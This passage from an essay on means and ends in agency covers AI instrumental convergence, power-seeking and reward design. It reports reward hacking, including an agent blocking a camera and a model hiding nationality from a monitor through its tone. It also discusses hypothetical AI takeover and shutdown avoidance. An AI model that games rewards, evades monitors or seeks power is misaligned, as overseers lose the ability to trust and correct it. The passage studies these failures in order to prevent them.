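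Grietzer reads Tao as describing a single excellence, which mathematicians value for itself and which includes elegant proofs, strong theorems and a sense of the larger story. He thinks it would be backwards to treat the sense of the larger story as merely a useful way to get many elegant proofs and strong theorems. On his reading, these qualities keep producing one another, and this is evidence that they belong together. He thinks people often argue like this. Someone who defends research in quantum physics by citing the technology that came from it need not think that technology is the only point of the research. The technology may be a sign that the research is part of something that is thriving.

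A claim like "excellent mathematics leads to excellent mathematics" could be true of almost anything that spreads, so Grietzer proposes a "material efficacy condition". For a practice to have an excellence of this kind, the actions within the practice that best display the excellence must, in ordinary circumstances, be roughly the ones that do most to produce more of it later. The excellence must also go together with many qualities that people can judge separately, such as clear exposition.

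| Option | Mathematical excellence now | Excellent mathematics it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A paper introducing a new method | 9 | 30 |
| A routine extension of a known result | 5 | 10 |
| A paper with a gap in its proof | 2 | 3 |
| Taking control of a funding council | 0 | 50 |

The two columns rank the three papers in the same order, so this example meets the condition. The condition compares only mathematical actions, so it excludes taking control of the council, even though that would lead to more excellent mathematics than writing any of the papers. A mathematician devoted to the practice will try to shape its future by writing the best paper.

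Grietzer says "roughly" and "in ordinary circumstances" because one can invent exceptions. Suppose a billionaire promised $100 billion for mathematical research if the distinguished mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand. The long division would then be the most useful mathematics Lurie could do, but far from the most excellent.

Whether real practices meet the condition is an empirical question. Tao proposes a universal notion of good mathematics only as a tentative conjecture. A field might also come to admire papers that lead to similar papers because their authors cite and promote one another. Checking for elegance and clarity would help to expose this, unless the field's taste in proofs had also drifted. Grietzer acknowledges that bad work can spread itself too. The condition is therefore necessary for a healthy practice but not sufficient.

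Grietzer's conclusion is also narrower than the claim that rational people have no goals. He allows that one can describe his mathematician as maximising expected utility, with an unnatural-looking utility function whose concepts mix actions with outcomes. He argues against a form of deliberation in which the agent evaluates outcomes separately from the actions that bring them about, and usually decides by the value of the outcomes. If an end can be an activity, the mathematician does have an end, which is to do excellent mathematics, and Grietzer has given a reason to think that the means are internal to it.

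### Acting as someone like me would act

In *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues rely less on ends of any kind. They suggest that people decide what to do by answering a question such as "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen had earlier contrasted this way of deciding with weighing consequences. Leibo and his colleagues think the brain draws on experience of what people in a community approve and disapprove of, and answers the question by completing a pattern, somewhat as a language model continues a text.

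Much of ordinary life fits this description. A man who lowers his voice when he enters a library has probably not considered what would happen if he didn't. Someone could still fit a utility function to his behaviour, or say that his end is to avoid disturbing the readers, but neither would show that he had compared the results of whispering and shouting. If the theory is right, it counts against the mechanistic claim for much of what people do.

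The account given by Leibo and his co-authors is less successful at eliminating means and ends, because the answer to "What does a person like me do in this situation?" is sometimes to find a means. If the library is closed and the man needs a book by tonight, a person like him looks for another library or asks a friend. Leibo and his co-authors can say that he thinks of the friend by completing a pattern too. But that would describe how he reasons about means, so it wouldn't show that he does without such reasoning.

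### Taking the bus to the office

The best reply to these denials is that a mathematician still has to do some things, such as travelling to work, as a means to doing mathematics. Grietzer himself asks whether she is practising mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines, and whether an AI mathematician is doing so when it opens a programming tool or harvests the Earth for computing power. He regards these as difficult questions with real answers. He concedes that to function, every practice must either blend with or rely on a "support practice", which deals with things like offices and money.

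Suppose the mathematician has a seminar at nine. The bus costs $3 and has a 90 per cent chance of getting her there on time, and a taxi costs $30 and has a 98 per cent chance. Both are external means to her being in the seminar room at nine. The standards of mathematics do not help her choose between them. She has to consider how likely each is to get her there on time, what it costs, and how much being late matters. If being late would be as bad for her as losing $200, the extra 8 percentage points are worth $16 to her, which is less than the extra $27 fare, so she should take the bus. If she were giving the seminar, and being late would be as bad for her as losing $500, the 8 points would be worth $40, and she should take the taxi.

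Grietzer answers that people should carry out support activities carefully, kindly, honestly and so on. This is good advice for a passenger, since it gives her a reason not to push ahead of an old man in the queue or drive off in a colleague's car. But it rules out neither the bus nor the taxi, because she can take either honestly and kindly.

Sylvan would call the journey a precondition and say that she makes it for the sake of mathematics. Sylvan's account keeps reasoning about parts and preconditions "in a subordinate role", as the way people get from their values to particular actions. Raz would say that her reason to take the bus comes from her reason to be at the seminar. Both explanations depend on the fact that the bus goes to the university. If the drivers went on strike, Sylvan and Raz would both expect her to look for another way to get there.

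Instrumental reasoning is therefore still part of how she acts, but not all of it. Her end comes from her values, which also exclude some ways of reaching it before she compares the rest. She settles almost everything about her trip to the office by instrumental reasoning, but rather little in the middle of a proof, because most of what she does there is already mathematics and she can judge it as such. The amphetamines are a harder case, since they might improve her proofs and also change what she is doing when she writes them.

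Predicting the mathematician's behaviour requires both parts. Her devotion to mathematical excellence alone doesn't help us predict where she goes when the buses stop running. But if we modelled mathematics as one more result for her to bring about by whatever works best, we would wrongly predict that she will give up writing papers and try to take over the funding council.

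## How power-seeking depends on what the goal is defined over

A mathematician who took over the funding council would be doing what AI safety researchers call power-seeking. They worry about it because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different ends to seek the same means. An assistant that wants signed forms and one that wants to cure cancer would both benefit from more money, and being switched off would stop either from pursuing its goal.

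### The premise about means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of the thesis in 2012. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in it. One is that certain things, such as power, would improve the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. The other is that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue those things. Getting from the first to the second takes some assumptions about the agents:

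1. The agent has an end and chooses whatever is most likely to achieve it.
2. For a wide range of ends, having more power makes success more likely.
3. Any means that makes success more likely is acceptable to the agent, whatever else it involves.
4. So agents with a wide range of ends will seek power.

The third premise assumes that means are external to ends. If the assistant's end is a signed form, gaining control of the neighbour's bank account would help, and nothing about the end counts against it. If the end is the neighbour's agreement, controlling his account doesn't help, because a yes he gives to get his money back is not an agreement. The assistant would still need electricity, a working telephone and enough time to explain the plan. Rejecting the third premise therefore rules out some kinds of power as useful means, but not all. And as with the six neighbours and the rumour,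 coercing one person might still help to get a genuine agreement from someone else.

An agent may also reject a means because it has other ends. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This objection works even if every means is external, as long as the agent cares enough about what the means would damage.

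The risk from power-seeking also depends on how much power agents want. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives a six-premise argument that Thorstad targets. It holds that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, and that building agents with the right goals will be much harder than building agents that merely look attractive to use. It also holds that some of the latter will seek power over humans, that this will scale until humanity has lost control altogether, and that this loss of control will be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad points out that the argument requires many agents to want enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Wanting some resources doesn't imply wanting that much power. For example, most people want a monthly salary, but few rob banks and even fewer want to rule the world.

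J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom recommends humility about a superintelligent machine's ends but not about its means. Gallow asks what such a machine would tend to do if we knew nothing about what it wanted. Thorstad (2024) reports in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that Gallow finds it would tend only to keep its options open, preserve its current goals and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering humans might close off options, because it would leave the machine fewer agents to interact with.

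*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. Abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to it, because the agent no longer has the goal. For example, if the homeowner loses interest in the fence on Tuesday, she is not irrational for failing to call the builder on Wednesday. One possible reply is that if she had foreseen this on Monday, when she still wanted the fence, signing a binding contract would have been a means to getting it.

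### Counting histories

The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner showed that the incentive to seek power depends on what an agent's goal ranks. He compared goals that rank sequences of observations, goals that rank sequences of actions and observations together, and goals that rank states. In his example, an agent flips pixels on a screen, and one of its possible first actions "kills" it, after which its actions no longer affect what it observes.

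In a smaller case, an agent presses button A or button B three times. If it presses A first, it dies, and the screen goes blank and stays blank whatever the agent presses next. If it presses B first, the screen shows a dot, and from then on A produces a circle and B a square. Dying allows only one sequence of observations, three blank screens, while surviving allows four, because the agent then chooses between two pictures twice.

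Suppose we draw a utility for each of these five sequences independently from the same continuous range. Each sequence is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the best one requires survival is 4/5. We can also show this without probabilities, by counting the 120 ways to assign five different utilities to the five sequences. In 24 of them the blank screens get the highest utility, and in the other 96 the agent does best by surviving.

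Now suppose the goal also ranks which buttons the agent presses. A dead agent can still choose between A and B twice, although the presses have no effect, so there are four possible histories with death and four with survival. The probability that survival is best falls to 4/8, or 1/2.

For goals over states, Turner assumes that the agent stays forever in the last state it reaches. If the agent cares about its average reward over time, only that final state matters. Here, the final state can be a blank screen, a circle or a square, and two of the three require the agent to survive.

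| What the goal ranks | Possibilities after death | Possibilities after survival | Probability that survival is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Actions and observations | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Final states | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

The differences grow with the number of choices. If the agent makes ten choices after the first instead of two, survival leaves 1,024 possible sequences of observations, and the probability that survival is best rises to 99.9 per cent for goals over observations. The probability stays at 2/3 for goals over final states and at 1/2 for goals that include actions.

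The first kind of goal resembles an end with external means, because it ranks what the agent will see without referring to the agent's actions. Putting the means into the goal does not necessarily make an agent safe, though. Turner compares the best behaviour under a random goal over actions to random twitching. Such a goal might rank pressing B, A and B above everything else for no reason, but half of these goals still favour survival.

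The result also depends on how we describe the case. If the screen shows which button the agent last pressed, a dead agent has four possible sequences of observations, so the probability for goals over observations also falls to 1/2. If a dead agent can't press buttons, death leaves only one possible history, so the probability goes back up to 4/5 even when the goal depends on actions.

The goals people would give an assistant are not random. Suppose the assistant's goal is the neighbour's agreement, and greeting him, explaining the plan and answering his questions takes all three steps. The means are internal to this goal, but the assistant can achieve it only by staying switched on, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off before it has finished. If its goal were only never to threaten anyone, it would do equally well switched on or off. In the first case, the assistant has a reason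 to stay on because its goal requires it to accomplish something, and this is true whether the means are internal or external.

In 2023 Turner added a warning that his comparison was technically correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He had come to think it misrepresented training, because reward functions are not goals and real systems' policies are not optimal.

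### Rearranged goals and real agents

In 2021, Turner and several colleagues published theorems about goals defined over states. Roughly, they proved that if one choice keeps open at least as many possible futures as another, the first is better under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second. Being switched off leaves only one future, so staying on is better under most rearrangements. They conjectured that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

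Thorstad objects that the theorems do not support this conjecture. "Power" in the theorems means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that seeks power in this sense may, for example, be trying to put itself in the best position to save the whales. Whether it would disempower anyone depends on its goals and what would satisfy them.

He also describes a way to reverse the result, which he calls Dreamland. In the small case, suppose pressing A leads to a dream the agent can never leave, instead of a blank screen. In the dream, the agent chooses one of four pictures of sheep at each of the two remaining steps. There are now 16 sequences of observations after A and still four after B, so the dream is the best option for a random goal over observations with probability 16/20, or 4/5. If counting sequences is a good guide to behaviour, engineers can keep agents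 from causing harm by offering them such a dream. If a sophisticated agent would instead regard the pictures as much the same, the number of sequences doesn't show what it will do, so we can't use that number to predict that it will avoid being switched off.

Instead of counting, a defender could argue that the outside world contains more of what agents are likely to care about than any dream of sheep does. This is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals agents will have, and the theorems do not establish it.

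Thorstad's most general objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to these actions, and in 18 of them helping is not the best action. That count gives us no reason to expect a person with even moderate moral understanding and motivation to harm her.

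Rearrangements would matter more if engineers often missed their intended goal. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen. For example, one agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. But he doubts that these mistakes will become large enough to threaten humanity, because more capable systems better understand what people want. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no, because this would cause unnecessary harm.

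That answer is some evidence that the model understands the objection, but only weak evidence of what a system would do during a long task with real resources. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and an assistant might explain well why forgery is wrong and still forge the signature.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli tried to extend the theorems to more realistic agents in 2022. They speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals, and that most settings would therefore produce power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved, and that even the speculation covers only advanced forms of reinforcement learning, not more sophisticated agents whose thinking may not fit such models.

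### Pursuing peace peacefully

The essay *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* accepts that useful AI systems will have to reason about means, and looks for a way for them to do so without ruthlessly seeking power. It suggests that an agent should consider how its means will change the agent itself. For example, Anton can get a free laptop if his old one is at least five years old, but it is only four, so he would have to lie. If he thinks of himself as separate from the world he acts on, he weighs the laptop against the other effects of lying. If he thinks of himself as part of that world, he also considers that lying now may make him more likely to lie later. He may want to become more honest, and telling the truth now would help.

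The essay applies the same idea to an agent whose goal is global peace. The agent could seize enough power to dominate the world, then impose peace. But if it foresees that seizing power would make its future versions greedier or more violent, it may prefer "pursuing peace peacefully". Suppose that peaceful methods have a 50 per cent chance of producing lasting peace. Domination has a 90 per cent chance of establishing peace, but in half of those cases the agent has become so violent that it then ruins the peace. Domination therefore has a 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent chance of producing lasting peace, so the agent should choose peaceful methods.

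This argument for peaceful methods is based on their effects, so whether it holds depends on facts about the agent. If the agent could save a copy of its original self and restore it after the conquest, the chance of ruining the peace might fall from 50 to 10 per cent. Domination would then succeed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time. Benjamin Franklin's argument for honesty has the same limitation.

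The essay also remarks that in a peaceful world people use only peaceful means. This suggests an internal relation, but a conqueror can agree that war is not peace and still say that peace will begin once the war is over. The end excludes conquest only if it is peace from now on, or a peace that people accept freely rather than one imposed on them. A saved copy would not help an agent with either of these ends, because the conquest itself would defeat them.

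### Loyal friends

Someone might hope to avoid power-seeking by building agents with a character instead of a goal. The opening post of the online discussion *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs?* compares two design errors. If engineers try to build a system that maximises human flourishing and get one that maximises something slightly different, its best strategy might be to take over the world first. If they instead try to build a loyal friend and get something slightly different, which the post calls a "schmoyal schmend", taking over the world is not obviously the best way to be one.

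On the post's account, a virtuous agent can still reason about consequences. A good friend who organises a birthday party, for example, has to work out who should bring the cake. She does this reasoning as part of trying to be a good friend.

One commenter replied that power helps with any goal, including virtue. An agent that wanted to be an equal partner with others could gain great power and then enforce equality on everyone. Another answered that a virtuous agent takes the virtuous action instead of trying to maximise virtue. For example, it refuses to lie, which is different from minimising the number of lies in the world. Grietzer's mathematician likewise writes the best paper she can instead of taking over the funding council to get more good papers written. But the first commenter asked how an agent could be made to take virtuous actions without optimising for them, and nobody in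 the discussion gave a precise procedure.

Difficult tasks raise a more serious problem. A third commenter argued that an agent whose character leads it to take on easy, limited tasks has little reason to seek power, but that people will want AI systems to do very hard things, such as stopping other AI systems from taking over. Becoming powerful may be the easiest way to do them. A loyal person could also have a reason to seek power. If her friend is dying of an incurable disease, loyalty gives her a reason to find a cure, and a laboratory and several billion dollars would help. Loyalty alone doesn't determine whom she may take them from, so she also needs justice, or some other virtue that concerns people who are not her friends.

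Small errors in a virtue can also be dangerous. A slightly too possessive friend may try to cut someone off from others, and a more powerful friend would be better at it. Perhaps fewer slightly wrong versions of loyalty than of human flourishing would lead an agent to take over the world, but the discussion includes no way to count them.

Power-seeking also depends on the time span the goal covers. One participant imagined a superintelligent child who wants as much candy as possible in the next ten minutes and cares about nothing later. The child would not spend those minutes conquering the world to increase candy production. Its end is simple and its means are external, but its short horizon gives it little use for power. In a later version of the thread, *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven agents?*, a commenter concluded that virtue-driven agents may be safer and seek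 power less, but that instrumental convergence still applies to them.

### Instrumental goals in artefacts

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, thinks it is a mistake to treat instrumental goals as faults that engineers can remove. He starts from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, but a bed is for sleeping on only because people made it and use it for that. Fourie regards AI systems as very complicated artefacts, whose ends come from training, the companies that deploy them and the people who use them.

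An artefact's end makes certain things necessary for it, which Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. A bed has to be roughly horizontal and strong enough to hold a sleeper, though nothing about wood requires it to be flat. Similarly, if engineers train a system to pursue an objective over a long period and then deploy it where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources, even though nobody told it to. Other instrumental goals arise by accident, when a user's request, a gap in the training data and some feature of the network happen to combine, much as the man in Aristotle's example goes to market for vegetables and meets someone who owes him money.

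Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals rather than expect to eliminate them. He suggests limiting what systems can do and how far ahead they plan. The second suggestion shows that the necessity is less fixed than he sometimes implies, since a designer who changes the end also changes what is necessary for it. Many instrumental goals are also helpful without being strictly necessary. For example, the assistant could probably get the neighbour's signature without more money, though more money would help.

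Which means are necessary also depends on whether they are internal to the end. If the homeowner asks the assistant to get a signed form, the assistant strictly needs only a signature that looks right. If she asks it to get the neighbour's agreement, the neighbour must understand the plan, have time to think about it and be free to say no.

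## How to specify a goal that restricts its means

The homeowner can ask for her neighbour's agreement in one sentence, but engineers who train an assistant by reinforcement learning have to turn that sentence into a rule for scoring what the assistant does. They could score the final state, forbid certain actions, score whole histories, give no credit for effects produced in certain ways, or have someone grade each step.

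### Scoring the final state

If the assistant earns 10 points for any signed form in the file, it gets the same reward whether the signature came from an explanation, a threat or a forgery. With the earlier odds, explaining earns 6 points on average and threatening earns 10, so the assistant does better to threaten.

The engineers can distinguish the methods by adding a fact to the final state, namely whether the log contains a threat. If the assistant loses 15 points for a logged threat, a threat that is certain to be logged earns −5.

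But the assistant loses points for the entry in the log, not for the threat itself. If a threat is logged with probability *p*, the assistant scores 10 − 15*p* on average by making it, which is more than 6 whenever *p* is below about 27 per cent. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers that threshold to 4 per cent but also gives the assistant a stronger reason to make threats where the log will miss them.

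*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a toy version of this problem. An agent on a grid earns a point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera points at the hole and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces an agent that blocks the camera's view with one box and then gets both into the hole. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that the designers would not want if they understood it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data released with the original experiment, that an agent with a neural network hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time and did what the designers intended 7.7 per cent of the time.

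### Forbidding actions

The engineers could instead give the assistant a list that forbids threats, forgery and lies. The homeowner can read and check such a list, and it works for anything somebody thought to include. But this one doesn't cover visiting the neighbour after his night shift, when he is too tired to read the plan.

*Aligning to Virtues*, an online essay about which values to give AI systems, argues that rules of this kind are rigid, and often too strict or too lax. Someone can obey a rule against lying and still mislead people. An action may also be harmless when one system does it and harmful when a million do. One assistant phoning a neighbour twice about a fence is no trouble, but he might stop answering his phone if every firm in town had an assistant making such calls. Adding more rules makes the list too strict. A ban on mentioning lawyers would stop the assistant from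 frightening the neighbour with a lawsuit, but also from telling him that he may want legal advice before he signs.

Engineers can add to the list whenever they notice something bad, but this works only if they can notice it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues call this approach patching. In one of their experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. By design, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70 per cent of the time, so a model that conveyed the nationality without mentioning it would score higher.

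Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that did this through its tone. Its summary said that a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. The monitor almost never flagged a problem. But the model's score fell sharply when the researchers changed the nationality and kept the correct answer the same, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality.

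The experiment shows that a model can get around a prohibition without ever visibly breaking it. It does not show that the penalty taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model earned points for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden route. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

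### Scoring histories

In most reinforcement learning, an agent's total score is the sum of its rewards for single steps, and each reward depends only on the current state and action. Such a reward function is called Markov. It can penalize a threat at the step where the assistant makes it, but it has more trouble with requirements about how steps relate to each other.

Suppose the assistant visits two neighbours, A and B, and asks each for a share of either $300 or $400. The homeowner doesn't mind which, as long as both neighbours get the same request. Let A₃₀₀ be the reward for asking A for $300, and so on. Whatever the four rewards are,

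(A₃₀₀ + B₃₀₀) + (A₄₀₀ + B₄₀₀) = (A₃₀₀ + B₄₀₀) + (A₄₀₀ + B₃₀₀).

The left side is the total score of the two equal treatments, and the right side is the total score of the two unequal ones. Since the totals are the same, the equal treatments cannot both score higher than both of the unequal ones. The engineers could make $300 for everyone the best policy, but then they would have chosen a price that the homeowner had left open.

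This is a variant of a counterexample in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). In the original, an agent has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. Any Markov reward that makes both of these policies optimal also makes the other two optimal. The paper also gives a more familiar example, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward ranks the four policies that do this above all the others.

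Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues picked sets of acceptable policies at random, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and found inexpressible sets under nearly all the conditions they tried. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. However, the algorithm needs a description of the environment, and a task with a suitable reward function in each of two environments may have none that works in both.

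One remedy is to add information to the state. If the state at B's door includes what the assistant asked A for, a reward of one point for making the same request again is enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that later work by Abel and others resolved one of the counterexamples by constructing a richer state. Another remedy is to score the whole history directly. Abel and colleagues set this aside partly because the number of histories grows so fast. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences of actions, too many to score one at a time. The engineers therefore need a general scoring rule, and to write it they have to know what an agreement is.

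Neither remedy helps with another of their counterexamples, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Suppose one assistant would threaten the neighbour if he refused and another would not, but he always agrees after the first explanation. The two assistants produce the same history, so any reward on histories gives them the same score. A homeowner who wants an assistant that *would* accept a refusal cares partly about what it would do in situations that don't arise. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies such "modal" tasks, which concern what is possible, as one of three kinds that Markov rewards have trouble expressing.

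### Cutting a causal path

An explanation and a threat can both lead the neighbour to sign the form. The explanation does so by changing what he knows, which may change what he wants, and the threat does so by making him afraid. A forgery puts his name on the form without involving him.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes rewarding an agent only for effects it produces through approved causal routes. To exclude effects produced through fear, the engineers calculate the reward as if the neighbour were only as frightened as he would have been after some default action, such as the assistant saying nothing. Without fear, a threat gives him no reason to sign, so it gets no reward. The explanation still gets a reward of 6. The engineers don't have to list the ways of frightening people, so the method also covers ways they didn't foresee.

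They designed it for what they call delicate parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and collects 10 points. If the engineers calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path, pushing him gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way.

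This differs from a penalty for pushing, and from an instruction to leave the person where he is. If he falls into the river by himself, the agent will take the short path. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt think this is often what people want, since the agent adapts to the world without using him as a means. But the homeowner wants something different. Suppose her brother has already frightened the neighbour, and the engineers hold his fear fixed at its present level. The assistant earns full credit for handing him a pen. It didn't cause his fear, so it hasn't used fear as a means, but the homeowner still doesn't have his agreement.

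The engineers also have to decide which part of the neighbour is delicate. Suppose they choose his preferences. He has a 60 per cent chance of signing after an explanation. Suppose 20 percentage points of that come from cases where he would have liked the fence all along and only needed to hear about it, and 40 from cases where the explanation changes what he wants. With his preferences held fixed, explaining earns 2 points instead of 6. This might suit a recommender system that should serve people's tastes without reshaping them. But the homeowner wants the neighbour to consider the plan, which can include changing his mind for good reasons.

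If engineers cut only the route through fear, the assistant can still forge his signature or mislead him about the shade. To exclude both, they would have to credit only the route through his understanding of the plan and distinguish understanding from being misled, so the diagram would contain most of a definition of agreement. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that drawing the diagram is hard in real settings and that deciding what is delicate is an ethical question. When effects extend over several steps, experiments alone usually cannot measure them along a single route, so engineers need a simulation or further assumptions.

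The method slowed the drift in users' preferences in a simulated recommender system without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Taking away an agent's reason to influence something makes the agent safe only if accidental influence is harmless. In the fence example, the assistant gets the same reward for a lawyer's letter that informs the neighbour and terrifies him as for a plain letter that informs him equally well, so it has no reason either to frighten him or to avoid doing so.

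### Grading steps instead of results

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A teacher who checks only answers gives him full marks, but one who checks each line does not. Training an AI system by assessing each step of its reasoning is called process supervision. Uesato and colleagues proposed it in 2022 for mathematical word problems, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023.

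An agent marked on each step is still influenced by results if it maximises its total marks, because an early step can make later marks easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed this with programming problems. Their model first wrote tests for a program, and another model marked the tests for correctness but not coverage. The first model then wrote the program and earned marks for passing its own tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, for example because they all had the same answer, and so earned high marks for bad programs.

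Their remedy, which they call MONA, changes what each step is trained to maximise:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: the reward for this step plus the expected rewards for all later steps.
- MONA: the reward for this step plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later.

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") trains an agent to optimize only one step ahead, so any longer plan has to come from the overseer's expectations about what will work.

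Suppose the assistant could first send the neighbour a friendly questionnaire about his worries, then later use the answers to put pressure on him. If this gets a signed form 90 per cent of the time, ordinary training credits the questionnaire with 9 points and an explanation with 6. Under MONA, the homeowner scores each opening step by how much she thinks it would help reach an agreement. She might give the questionnaire 2 and the explanation 6. She can score the questionnaire low without suspecting anything about it, simply because she sees little use for it.

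With MONA, the programming model scored lower but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of good tests. The loan model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not change its decisions. Heath reports that in the camera experiment, hacking fell from 91.5 per cent to zero and intended behaviour rose from 7.7 to 99.9 per cent. The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about long tasks.

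The benefit depends on where approval comes from. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues based approval of a loan summary on how well a second, fixed model did with it, the summaries again contained the hidden nationality, because including it led to better decisions. The homeowner would make the same mistake if she based her approval of the questionnaire on how many neighbours signed. Farquhar and colleagues order the sources of approval by how much each depends on results. At the safe end, the overseer approves only steps that would help her finish the task herself. Next, she predicts how useful a step will be without seeing what follows, as in their main experiments. At the other end, she waits for the result and scores the step by it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

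An overseer who approves only of what she understands will also miss good ideas. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. AlphaGo would probably not have learned that move under MONA, which gives up some of the unforeseen solutions that make external ends attractive. Giving them up would be pointless in Go, because the rules define winning completely. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues think MONA is most valuable when people can't reliably judge either the results or the steps, and in early 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

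The method does not help when the bad behaviour takes only one step. Forging a signature is a single action, and the homeowner will approve of it if she thinks the signature is real. The method also does not prevent a model from pursuing a long plan for reasons that do not come from this training.

Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera experiment with one that had to learn. Two classifiers estimated how likely a step was to belong to intended behaviour and to hacking, respectively, and the reward was the difference between their estimates. The best run produced no hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely completes its task has few chances to cheat at it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned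 approval is safe.

### Honest now and honest later

Grading by step leaves open what the overseer should approve of. In The Gradient, Grietzer proposes a decision rule for an agent that cares about a quality such as honesty. The agent scores each possible action on how honest it is, up to some limit, and on how much honesty to expect from the agent's own later actions, up to a lower limit. It then adds the two scores and takes the action with the highest total.

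For example, let the limits be 10 and 3, and suppose that *n* later honest conversations are worth 3*n*/(*n* + 10) points. Five are worth 1 point and 50 are worth 2.5, but the total never reaches 3. The neighbour asks the assistant for the largest share the homeowner would pay. If the assistant tells him, she will replace it after five more conversations. If it openly declines to reveal her limit, she will keep it for 50 more. If it invents a figure, she will be so pleased that she recommends it to a firm with a million customers, and it would be honest with all of them.

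| What the assistant does | Honesty now | Later honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him her limit | 9 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Openly declines to tell him | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Invents a figure | 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The assistant declines to answer. It gives up a little candour for the sake of later honesty, but it will not lie even for a million honest conversations. Since later honesty can add at most 3 points, the assistant will never choose an action that is more than 3 points less honest than an alternative. Weighting an agent's own lies more heavily than other people's did not stop it from lying to prevent enough of theirs, because the possible gain had no limit. Limiting the gain prevents this with ordinary numbers.

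Grietzer suggests that a fuller version would add a third value for the future honesty of everyone else. If this value were capped at 2, a lie that made the whole world honest forever would score at most 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, while telling the neighbour her limit would still score at least 10.

The assistant is still maximising utility at any moment, because it picks the action with the highest expected total and the honesty of the act is part of the outcome. But this differs from the kind of deliberation Grietzer rejects, since the act itself can account for 10 of the 13 points.

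However, the function that the agent maximises changes over time. An act counts for up to 10 points while the assistant is deciding whether to do it. But if the assistant expects 50 later honest conversations, losing one of them lowers its score by less than 0.01 points. Like the man who takes money on Monday for a lie on Tuesday, it could therefore agree to a lie that it will later refuse to tell. It could avoid this only by foreseeing the refusal and counting the promise itself as dishonest.

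The rule also covers only the quality it scores. "If you don't sign, her brother will break your windows" may be honest. To exclude this threat, the assistant also needs a score for kindness or respect, and a way to combine the scores. Grietzer wants agents to have several such qualities but defers the question of how they fit together.

### Training for virtues

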